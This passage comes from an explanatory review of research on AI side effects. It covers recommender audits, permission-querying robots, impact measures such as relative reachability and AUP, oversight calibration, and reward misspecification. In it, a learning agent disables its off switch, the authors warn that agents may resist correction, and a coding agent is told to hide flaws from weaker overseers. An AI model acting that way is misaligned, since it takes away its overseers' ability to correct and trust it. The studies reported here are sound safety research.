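The experiment also bears on why the algorithm selects hostile posts. If hostility were an incidental side effect, X could reduce it with little loss of engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. They also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts as a whole got more than other posts. Both results suggest that X could reduce hostility without losing much engagement. However, people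 who saw fewer hostile posts liked and reposted slightly less, and those who saw more did so slightly more, so a larger experiment might find a real loss. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment with a ranking that played down toxic posts and the most prolific users. The ranking reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### What each method needs

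A unit test needs only a toy world and a training method, so developers can run it before they have a product. Estimating preference shifts requires records of past choices and a believable model of the people who made them. The company that runs a recommender has these records, but outsiders usually don't. If outsiders can find enough willing participants, they can audit a live system without the platform's help, as Milli, Gauthier and Piccardi and their colleagues did. But a live recommender is already affecting its users, and the company may change it during the study without telling anyone.

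All of these methods also need someone to name the variable. Suppose a recommender makes people sleep less. A unit test would detect this only if its designer had built tiredness into the toy world. Carroll and colleagues' model would learn nothing about sleep from lists of items and choices unless someone included the time of day. Milli and colleagues could have asked their participants how they had slept, but did not.

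Asking a broad question partly avoids this problem. Gauthier and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, and someone who was sleeping badly might give a lower answer even if no one had thought to ask about sleep. The researchers found no significant effect. But many things affect life satisfaction, so losing half an hour's sleep a night could easily have too small an effect to show up in the answers.

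## Asking people which changes matter

Auditors who don't know what to measure can ask the people affected, and the system itself can ask them before it makes changes. Suppose a household robot has to cross a building to turn off a switch. It can predict that one route would dirty a carpet and another would require opening a door, but it hasn't been told whether its owner minds either. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works out which questions such a robot should ask.

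Zhang and colleagues describe the robot's surroundings as a list of features, such as whether the carpet is clean and whether the door is shut. Free features are those the robot knows it may change, and locked features are those it knows it must leave alone. The rest are unknown. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the owner says otherwise, so it starts with the best plan that changes only free features. Asking about every unknown feature might lead to a better plan, but Zhang and colleagues reject this as unbearably tedious for the owner. They let the robot interrupt once, to ask about at most k features.

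### Which features are worth a question

Suppose four routes lead to the switch.

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Through the door, moving a box out of the way | Door, box | 8 |
| Over the carpet | Carpet | 9 |
| Through the door, walking round the boxes | Door | 14 |
| Along the corridor | None | 20 |

If the robot asks nothing, it takes the corridor. To find out which questions could help, it first plans as if the owner minds nothing. The fastest plan changes the door and the box, so both go on a list of relevant features. The robot then plans again with various combinations of these features locked. With the door locked, the best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet joins the list. With the carpet and the box locked, the robot walks round the boxes, and with the carpet and the door locked, it takes the corridor again. These plans add no new features,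 so the search ends. If none of the plans opens a cupboard door, that door stays off the list and the robot needn't ask about it.

In the worst case, each additional relevant feature doubles the number of plans to compute. But the robot can skip many combinations of locked features, because locking a feature that a plan doesn't change has no effect on that plan. In an example with four relevant features, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm skipped 11 of the 16 combinations.

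The robot then chooses its questions by minimax regret. Let Q be the features it asks about, C the features the owner would really allow it to change, and u(Q, C) the value of its best plan once it has heard the answers. The maximum regret of Q is the largest possible value of

u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C),

where Q′ is any other set of k features and C is any set of permissions. In this example, it is the most time the robot could lose by asking about Q instead of something else. The robot picks the Q for which this number is smallest.

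If the robot can ask only one question, it should ask about the carpet. At worst, the owner refuses but would have allowed the door, and the robot spends 20 seconds in the corridor instead of 14 walking round the boxes, a regret of 6 seconds. Asking about the door or the box could lead to a regret of 11 seconds, if the owner minds everything except a dirty carpet. If the robot can ask two questions, the possibilities are as follows.

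| Questions | Worst case | Time taken | Time after the best other pair | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Owner allows only door and box | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Door and box | Owner allows only carpet | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Carpet and box | Owner allows only door and box | 20 | 8 | 12 |

A greedy robot would ask about the door and the box, because the fastest route needs both. This is a poor choice if the owner is hard to predict, since a single refusal rules out the route. If the owner allows each change with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, asking about the carpet and the door gives an average time of 13 seconds, against 15.5 for the greedy pair. At 95%, the greedy pair is slightly better, at 8.9 seconds against 9.3. Zhang and colleagues found much the same in their simulations, where the greedy method did as well as the alternative only when the owner was almost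 certain to agree. The choice of questions hardly mattered when the owner was almost certain to refuse.

### The office experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated office of 6 × 6 cells with ten carpets in random positions. The robot started in one corner and moved up, right or diagonally towards a switch in the opposite corner. It received a random penalty between 0 and 1 for crossing a bare cell and none for crossing a carpeted one, so routes over the carpets generally had lower penalties. Two edges of the office had no carpets, which guaranteed at least one safe route. They ran 1,500 trials, each with a different arrangement of carpets.

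Each set of questions received a score from 0, for the lowest achievable maximum regret, to 1, for questions that gave the robot no useful information. The minimax method always matched an exhaustive search and was much faster when k was larger. The greedy method often did as well when k was small, but fell behind as k rose. Once the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions scored well. The minimax method had its biggest advantage when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. The scores don't measure how much time a real robot would save or how real owners would answer.

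Owners may also attach conditions, such as letting the robot open a door as long as it shuts it again. In another test, the greedy method used both its questions on one door, asking whether the robot could open it and whether it could leave it open. The minimax method asked about the door and the carpet, because shutting a door takes only one extra step.

A badly chosen question wastes the robot's time but doesn't make it less safe, because the robot still changes only what the owner has allowed. Approximate versions of the method are therefore reasonable for larger problems. But the protection covers only the features on the robot's list. If the cat sleeps in the corridor and isn't on the list, the robot will treat the corridor as safe. An owner who agrees to an open door may also forget that the cat can get out through it.

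The office always had one safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, presents an algorithm for a robot that has no plan it knows is safe. The algorithm asks about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

AI agents built on language models face a similar choice when they work on someone's computer. If an agent asks permission for every command, supervising it is tedious, and the user may start agreeing without reading. If it never asks, it has dropped the rule that unknown features are locked. Minimax regret would offer something in between, but it would require the agent to know everything each command could change. An agent about to run a long script written by someone else probably doesn't know this, unlike a robot in a grid of 36 cells.

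### Learning from complaints

A robot can learn about a side effect that nobody listed when someone objects to it. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed that a robot already in use should learn a penalty for its side effects from feedback and then plan again. They give a fuller account in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

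The robot's main task still comes first, but the owner lets the robot do it worse by up to a set amount, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call slack. Among the plans that stay within the slack, the robot picks the one with the lowest penalty. Suppose the owner in our example doesn't mind the open door but gives a dirty carpet a penalty of 5 and a moved box a penalty of 10. With no slack, the robot takes the 8-second route and moves the box. With one second of slack, it crosses the carpet. With six seconds, it walks round the boxes and does no harm.

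Six seconds is the least slack that avoids all the harm. To calculate it, the robot finds its best plan, then the best plan with no harmful actions, and takes the difference in time between the two. If every plan includes a harmful action, the owner has to decide how much delay to accept for a partial improvement. Within the slack, the method also ignores how small a penalty is. If a dirty carpet had a penalty of only 0.1, a robot with six seconds of slack would still spend five of them keeping it clean.

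Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on simulated grids of 15 × 15 cells. In one task, a robot pushed a box across a floor where some surfaces were easy to spoil. In the other, a car could splash through puddles, with a penalty of 10 if pedestrians were nearby and 5 if not. The robot couldn't ask about every situation, so it used a statistical model to extend the answers to the rest.

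The robot needed the fewest examples when it learned from corrections, in which a person watches it, stops it when it does something unacceptable, and shows it what to do instead. Asking a person to approve or reject randomly chosen actions also greatly reduced the damage after 500 questions, provided the person rejected everything harmful. When the person objected only to severe harm, the robot went on causing mild harm. Demonstrations were less reliable, even in large numbers, because the robot treated its own plan as harmful wherever it differed from the demonstration. An owner who walks down the corridor to pick up the post could therefore teach it to avoid a door that is acceptable to use.

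Each of these methods would take a lot of effort from a real owner. Corrections require someone to watch constantly, and some tests used up to 7,000 questions. Judging a single action is also hard without seeing what it leads to.

A more basic problem is that the robot can learn only in terms of what it represents. In one version of the box-pushing test, its description of the world recorded whether it was pushing the box but not what kind of surface it was on. It received complaints about pushing the box over a rug but not over bare floor, and could not tell the two situations apart. Feedback became much less effective because the surface was an unmodelled variable and complaints could not add it to the model.

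But the person who complains usually knows about the rug and can do something about it directly. Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a method in which a helper watches the robot and rearranges the room, choosing from 24 changes such as covering the rug or moving a vase. After watching at most five runs, the helper could pick a change that prevented the avoidable damage without altering the robot's route. Feedback failed in the same test, partly because the robot's description again lacked the necessary features and partly because the researchers gave the robot no slack. However, a change to the room that suits one task may get in the way of another.

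### Which side effects people report

People can give feedback only on changes they notice. The survey that gave the soaked pedestrians example in the opening section classifies side effects partly by whether they stop the system from finishing its task, since those that do are easier to notice. It also classifies them by whether the system can observe them. A robot that can't detect a broken vase can't report it, so its owner finds out only by seeing the damage.

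Saisubramanian and colleagues' feedback method covers harm that appears immediately after an action and that the robot can attribute to that action. It doesn't cover a carpet that wears thin after a thousand crossings, because the wear can't be attributed to any single crossing. The owner may not even connect the wear with the robot. The people who notice a side effect may also have no way to report it. A car's passenger can complain to the manufacturer about a bumpy ride more easily than a pedestrian can about being splashed.

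The same biases probably affect the public record. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a repository of side effects in deployed AI systems, drawn from news articles and research papers. Each entry records the setting, the side effect, the place and the date. Its creators hope it will help researchers test their methods on something more realistic than grids. It can also suggest features for a designer's list. But newspapers are much more likely to report that a vacuum cleaner caught a sleeping woman's hair than that it slowly wore out a carpet, so the number of entries for each kind of side effect is a poor guide to how often that kind occurs.

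### What people want but never mention

A system might avoid asking some questions by working out what people want from how they already behave. Stuart Armstrong, who devised the widget example, divides variables into three groups for this purpose. Suppose an AI is told to drive someone to the airport as fast as possible. The arrival time is a stated objective. The passenger's survival is an unstated objective, which matters a great deal but which nobody thought to mention. Free variables are things that nobody cares about for their own sake. The instructions omit both unstated objectives and free variables, so the AI has to tell them apart.

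An AI could study trips by human drivers and look for what they have in common. But every successful trip adds carbon dioxide to the air, so the AI might conclude that drivers want more of it. Armstrong suggests adding examples of bad trips, which also raise carbon dioxide and so make it a less likely goal. The AI would also need to know that these trips were bad but not as bad as possible, since a driver who takes a wrong turning isn't trying to kill anyone. Armstrong labels carbon dioxide "free" because people mind its consequences and not the gas itself, but even with this correct label, an AI that ignored those consequences could do harm.

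The AI also learns nothing from a variable that never changes in the examples. If no passenger has died on the recorded trips, and no driver has slowed down to avoid a fatal crash, the records contain no evidence that survival matters. Armstrong proposes asking people about possible unstated objectives, or collecting examples from very different situations, including imaginary ones. He expects questions to work better for something simple, such as whether a heart is beating, than for health and well-being.

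Both difficulties appear in an experiment that used even less evidence. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) asked what a robot could learn from the state of a room when it arrives. Suppose Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and the vase is intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. The robot can infer that she does care, even though she only told it to go to the purple door.

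The method considers possible sets of preferences θ and looks for the one that makes the observed state s₀ most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(path | θ),

where the sum runs over every path Alice could have taken that ends in s₀. It assumes she usually picks the better action when the difference is large and acts almost at random when it is small. For a simpler calculation, suppose Alice either never walks through the vase or doesn't care and walks through it on half her trips. If the robot begins by thinking these equally likely, one trip with the vase intact raises the probability that she cares to 67%. After five trips, it is 97%, because a careless Alice would have had only a 1 in 32 chance of leaving the vase whole.

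The robot then adds these inferred preferences to its stated objective, with a weight the researchers tune. In Shah and colleagues' small test worlds, it walked round the vase and avoided stepping on a toy train. It also picked apples without instructions, because it found two in a basket that had started empty. In another world, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the train running, and the robot used the other when the train needed it.

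Some of the robot's inferences came from coincidences of the kind Armstrong describes. It concluded that Alice slightly liked standing on carpets, because her likely routes crossed them. It also concluded that she disliked batteries, because the room would have ended up in nearly the same state whether she wanted fewer batteries or a working train. Neither mistake affected its behaviour in these tests. The robot no longer inferred a liking for carpets when it didn't know where Alice had started and had to consider many more routes.

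The other difficulty arose with a vase in a far corner, nowhere near Alice's route. In the simple calculation, the vase's probability of surviving is 1 whether or not she cares about it, so the robot learns nothing, however many trips she makes. The vase was in the robot's path, and the robot broke it. When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point, the robot also considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and this time it went round.

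Shah and colleagues describe their assumptions as unrealistic. They gave the robot a complete model of how the room works and a list of features that already included broken vases, so it only had to work out how much each feature mattered. They also point out that people want some things that their own actions don't maintain, such as oxygen in the air. It is there in spite of what people do, so the method wouldn't infer that anyone wants it. And since Alice's inferred preferences tend to favour leaving the room as it is, they often conflict with what she has just asked for. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask her about the conflict.

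They compared their robot with two others that penalised changes without trying to work out whether anyone minded. Both avoided the vase in the far corner, but neither would put a new battery in the train unless its stated objective rewarded keeping the train running, and one broke the moving train to keep it in the same place.

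## Impact measures that flag change without naming the variable

The robots that spared the vase in the far corner used impact measures. An impact measure is a number that represents how much a system has changed its surroundings, and a designer can compute it without listing the changes that matter. The designer can multiply this number by a weight and subtract the result from the robot's score, so that the robot disturbs things only when the gain exceeds the penalty. An auditor can also review every action whose impact is above some threshold. Both uses are meant to approximate the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that whatever the objective omits should stay as it is.

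Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the design of an impact measure into two choices. The designer chooses a baseline, and then a deviation measure, which is the rule for calculating how far the world is from that baseline. At each step the robot receives

r − β·d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for its task, s is the present state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and β is the weight.

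### Distance from the starting state

The simplest impact measure counts how many things differ from their starting state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) notes that such penalties treat moving a box the same as wedging it permanently in a corner, since the box has moved in both cases.

A designer could instead penalise the robot when it can no longer get back to the starting state. This penalty reaches its maximum the first time that happens, so a robot that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues showed this problem in a small simulated world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The robot can push the box sideways, where it remains movable, or take a shorter route that pushes the box permanently into a corner. Even after the sideways push, the robot can't restore the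 exact starting state, because it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both routes therefore carried the maximum penalty, and the robot took the shorter one.

### Counting the states still within reach

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, looks at every state the robot could have got to:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all possible states x, of which there are |S|. R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. R(s; x) is γⁿ if the shortest way takes n steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and 0 if there is no way. The "max" means that only losses in reachability count.

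We can calculate this for a room with three places: left, right and a detour between them. The robot starts on the left and has to get to the right. A vase stands on the direct line, so going straight takes one step and breaks it, while the detour takes two steps and leaves it whole. Nobody can mend the vase. The robot can be in any of the three places, and the vase can be whole or broken, so the room has six possible states.

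Suppose the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had stayed put, and γ is 1, so that distance doesn't matter. The robot can reach all six states while the vase is whole, because it can always break the vase later, but only three once the vase is broken. Going straight therefore has an impact of 3/6, or 0.5, and the detour has an impact of 0.

If the robot earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step, going straight earns 9 and the detour earns 8. The robot takes the detour when 0.5β is more than 1, so β must be above 2. But a very large β would stop a robot from doing tasks that require breaking something. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, want a robot that is making an omelette to break the eggs. If our robot had no detour and could only do its task by breaking something, it would stay still once β exceeded 18.

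The measured impact is higher for larger accidents, but each additional breakage adds less to it. If the room held many vases, each breakage would halve the number of states within reach. The first would add 0.5 to the impact, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The measure would therefore give a robot that had already broken ten vases little reason to avoid breaking an eleventh.

### Random goals

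Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at how well the robot could pursue other goals. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and the designer's true objective may be one of them. A robot that stays able to pursue many different goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it what that is. They call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

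Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the robot's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ·Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s).

Here R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight on the penalty, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could earn on auxiliary goal i if it started with action a. Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over the auxiliary goals, so the penalty is a proportion of what the robot could otherwise achieve.

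The auxiliary goals can be random. Suppose one of them gives the six states of our room these scores:

| Vase | Left | Detour | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Broken | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For a very patient robot, only the best state it can reach and stay in matters. If it does nothing, it can still get 0.8. If it breaks the vase, it can get only 0.6, so the penalty is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The detour has no penalty. Using this goal therefore penalises breaking the vase, although nobody chose the goal with vases in mind.

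If the highest score had been in the bottom row, breaking the vase would not have lowered the best score attainable under this goal, and the same is true of half of all random goals. With five independent goals, the penalty for breaking the vase would be zero about once in 32 tries. With a great many goals, the penalty approaches 1/8, because the best of six random scores averages 6/7 and the best of three averages 3/4. The robot would then take the detour if λ were above 8.

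### Who gets the blame

Suppose a cat is about to knock the vase over. The table shows the impact under three baselines. Both gains and losses in the share of reachable states count as impact.

| What happens | Starting state | Robot never acted | Robot skipped its last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat breaks the vase while the robot waits | 0.5 at every later step | 0 | 0 |
| The robot saves the vase from the cat | 0 | 0.5 at every later step | 0.5 once |
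| The robot breaks the vase, with no cat involved | 0.5 at every later step | 0.5 at every later step | 0.5 once |

If the baseline is the starting state, the measure penalises the robot for changes the cat causes, just as it would penalise the greenhouse program for a dry summer. The robot therefore has a reason to interfere with anything that would change by itself. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt and a hungry customer at the end. Robots using relative reachability or AUP's measure with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

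If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the measure no longer penalises the robot for what the cat does. But if the robot saves a vase that would have broken, the measure penalises it at every step until the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded a robot for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to where it would break. With this baseline and several of the deviation measures, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

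Turner and colleagues introduced the baseline in the last column, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalised once for saving the vase, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by undoing its work. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. A vase that the robot has just placed on the belt is still whole, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The remedy is to simulate the robot doing nothing further, once with the action and once without it, and compare the two futures.

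A baseline of doing nothing can also hide side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would soon crash if it did nothing. The baseline would not penalise the car for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilt it too. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, worry that an automated driver might decide that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

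The designer must also decide whether the measure should flag gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses. AUP flags gains so that people know when, for example, a robot disables its own off switch and becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. But it also flags mending a vase as strongly as breaking one.

### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues compared these choices on simple learning agents, with 20 runs for each combination. Relative reachability and AUP's measure did well in the sushi, vase and box worlds when the baseline was skipping the last action. However, they chose the penalty's weight, β, by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one with the best results on a hidden score that included the side effect. Choosing the weight therefore required naming the side effect, even though calculating the penalty did not.

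Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small worlds, including one where the agent could bump into a person and one where it could disable its off switch. A version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests. A version that learned from experience alone disabled the off switch. Relative reachability failed two tests when it used a different baseline and counted only losses, but they expected it to pass both if it used the same baseline and way of counting changes as AUP. They used 30 random auxiliary goals by default and found that five were enough.

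They also suggest choosing the weight without knowing the side effect, by starting with a very cautious agent and lowering λ until the agent does something useful. The same method would work with β in our room. As we lowered β from 100, the robot would start accepting necessary breakages at 18 and unnecessary ones only at 2. This method would work less well if the harmful shortcut saved a lot of time and the task required large changes.

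When λ was above 1, AUP agents never finished the task. Reaching the goal ended the run, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore the full λ, while the reward was only 1. If the penalty were used as an alarm, it would be at its maximum when the agent did what its designers wanted.

### A world with billions of states

In a gridworld with a few dozen states, a computer can calculate which states can be reached from each state. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in a much larger world based on John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living one dies unless it has two or three. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it, and a small disturbance can spread a long way.

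The agent earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing and are easy to ruin, like the vase. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the green cells after the agent has finished with those in a copy of the world where it never acted. The score is roughly the amount of green one would have to move, create or remove to make the two match. They insist that designers use this score only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells and nothing else.

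In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent then spent a million steps learning how its actions affected its ability to pursue this goal, and 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty. The schedule varied slightly between tasks. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training.

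| Task | Side effects, as a share of those with ordinary training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal helped. Turner and colleagues suspect that ruining a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. But the choice of goal mattered. When they replaced the learned number with a random formula, AUP reduced side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells and hardly at all in the others. Using four or eight goals didn't bring the improvement they had expected from the gridworld results.

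A simple penalty for distance from the starting state protected green cells better than AUP in two of the three tasks without random growth, though the agent received less reward. Without random growth, the agent causes most of the change, so the starting state is a reasonable baseline. Where yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the simple penalty wandered and usually received no reward.

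The agents were tested on levels they had trained on, and the penalty didn't prevent damage during training. Raising the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### From a penalty to an alarm

These experiments tested the measure as a penalty, and the side-effect score doesn't show why a penalty failed. An agent may ruin a green pattern because the measure hardly changed, or because the measure rose but the reward outweighed the penalty. To judge whether the measure would work as an alarm, an auditor would need a record of its value at every action and of any harm that followed.

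In our room, an alarm is easy to set if γ is 1, since any threshold between 0 and 0.5 separates the broken vase from the detour. If γ is 0.9, so that distant states count for less, and we compare each action with doing nothing, breaking the vase scores 0.45. The two steps of the detour score 0.05 and 0.03, because every step takes the robot further from some states. A threshold of 0.1 still works for single actions, but it would miss a carpet wearing out over a thousand crossings if each crossing scored less than 0.1. Adding up the scores could catch slow damage, but then about twelve steps of harmless pacing would score as high as a broken vase.

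The measure also gives the same reading for anything that can change only once. If the robot broke the seal on a new box of nails instead of a vase, the six states and all the calculations would be the same. An auditor can reduce such false alarms by asking people about the specific change, which is much easier once the change has been flagged. But in a real house or computer system, permanent changes happen constantly, and most are as harmless as breaking the seal.

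### Things missing from the robot's model

Suppose the robot's description of the room records only the robot's position, so the vase is an unmodelled variable. With γ at 1, the robot can reach all three remaining states whichever way it goes, so the relative reachability penalty for going straight is 0. AUP's penalty is also 0, because every auxiliary goal gives a state the same score whether the vase is whole or broken. Changing the penalty weight or adding more random goals would not change this.

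Random goals can therefore detect harm to things that nobody has named as valuable, but only if the robot's model represents those things or something they affect. If the broken vase left shards that slowed the robot's wheels, many goals would become harder and the penalty would rise, even if the model contained no vases. The penalty would probably not rise when the greenhouse lamps draw moths away from the meadow, because the moths do not affect anything the program can do.

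SafeLife offers some evidence of the same limit. As agents were trained on more levels, side effects tended to increase, and agents using a single compressed number also earned less reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that one number could not represent so many levels properly. A network that compresses a whole scene into one number has to discard some information, and the designer doesn't choose which information it discards.

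In an earlier paper, Turner and colleagues suggest using auxiliary goals related to the robot's work. For example, a factory robot could first learn to handle vases, clean floors and operate equipment, and then be penalised for losing any of those abilities. This should make the penalty more sensitive to broken vases and dirty floors, but someone must first think to include vases and floors.

### Waiting for the true objective

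*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) defines the problem that such penalties are meant to solve. An agent starts work without knowing its true objective, though it has some idea of which objectives are possible. A person later reveals the true objective, and the agent pursues it from then on. The problem is how the agent should act until it learns that objective.

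They prove that the best policy balances the reward the agent can expect before the correction against its ability to pursue the possible objectives afterwards. If the chance of a correction is p at every step, the agent should act as if its reward in state s were

(1 − p)·R̄(s) + p·E(V(s)),

while discounting the future more steeply than usual. R̄(s) is the average reward that the possible objectives give to s. V(s) is the most the agent could earn from s onwards once it knew the true objective, and E averages this over the possibilities.

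The result also links the weight on the penalty to the chance of correction. Turner and colleagues rewrite the solution as the average reward minus a penalty for lost ability, weighted by p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a correction comes at the next step. The weight is 1 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. So an agent that expects no correction has no reason to keep its options open, even though its mistakes may last longest.

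The penalty depends on which objectives the agent considers possible. If none of them involves a vase, the agent incurs no penalty for breaking it. Turner and colleagues admit that this set of objectives is hard to specify. They also warn that preserving an agent's abilities isn't always good, since the agent may protect them by preventing people from correcting it.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on this problem in two of the gridworlds, revealing the true objective at the tenth of 20 steps. Over 1,000 random objectives, AUP beat an ordinary agent 78% of the time in the world with a crate that could get stuck, but only 49% of the time in the world with a person the agent could bump into. They don't know why the results differ. The second result suggests that harming a person may make little difference to achieving a typical random goal, so random goals may be a poor stand-in for what people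 want. AUP did far better in both worlds when the true objective was to finish the task without the side effect. They have not proved that AUP solves their formal problem, only that the solution has a similar form.

### Adjusting the weight from experience

Instead of fixing the weight in advance, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent works. They also replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other source of scores. In each state there is a safe baseline action, such as handing the decision to a person. The penalty for another action is

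Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

where qᵢ is overseer i's score and a₀ is the baseline action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is its own estimate of how good the action is. Afterwards, someone or something measures the harm as a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes to

λ + η(ℓ − α).

The target α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments to the weight. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a harmless one.

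This rule limits the average loss over T actions to at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ* is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline action. The proof is short. Each loss above the target pushes the weight up, so a long run of excess losses would push it past λ*. But from there the agent does only what is safe, and the weight comes down again. The total excess is therefore limited, and its share of the average shrinks as T grows. With a target of 5%, an initial weight of 0, λ* at 2 and η at 0.1, the limit is 26% after 100 actions and 7.1% after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

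Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems, using an agent that was sometimes told to hide a flaw in its most thorough solution. Ten weaker models reviewed each solution but saw only a few of the project's files. With a target of 5%, the method chose flawed solutions 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% without oversight. It solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12% for always taking the most cautious solution and 29% for the agent without oversight. In a gridworld where the danger varied with the seasons, it earned 70, compared with 62 for AUP with a fixed weight, at nearly the same rate of harm.

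The guarantee requires a harmless baseline action in every state, which a car on a winding road may not have. It also requires every other action to change at least one overseer's score. Overseers can notice things that are missing from the agent's model, as a passer-by would notice wet clothes. But if they all score a harmful action the same as the baseline, no weight will stop the agent from taking it. If their scores differ only slightly, the weight has to be very large. For example, if a harmful action is worth 1 to the agent and moves the overseers' total score by only 0.01, the weight may have to reach 100. With the numbers above, the limit would then not help during the first thousand actions.

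Finally, someone has to measure the loss. Overman and Bayati show that moderate delays and random errors in the measurements do little damage to the guarantee, but failing to measure a harm is more serious. If our robot broke a vase every day and nobody looked, every recorded loss would be 0, and the weight would fall by 0.005 after each action. After 400 actions it would have dropped from 2 to 0, and the robot would have no penalty. In the basic version the weight could then become negative, which would reward the robot for departing from the baseline, though Overman and Bayati didn't let it fall below zero in their software test.

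Even with perfect measurements, a target of 5% can allow a harmful action one time in twenty for as long as the agent runs. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately for those.

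## Experiments in which the damage appeared only in more capable agents

An agent can pass an audit and then fail the same audit after its developers make it larger or train it longer. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed this by training agents of different abilities on the same flawed objectives. With some objectives, small agents behaved acceptably, but agents above a certain size suddenly did much worse.

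### Nine flawed objectives

The agents learned from rewards in four simulations. In one, the agent controlled a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In another, it tightened or relaxed COVID restrictions on a five-stage scale in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it flew the plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

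For each simulation, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward, which is a formula for what people want, and one or more proxy rewards that differed from it. They trained the agents only on a proxy reward, then scored the agents' behaviour with the true reward. The table shows what happened as the agents got larger.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
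| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | – |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
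| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. Pan and colleagues call these sudden falls phase transitions.

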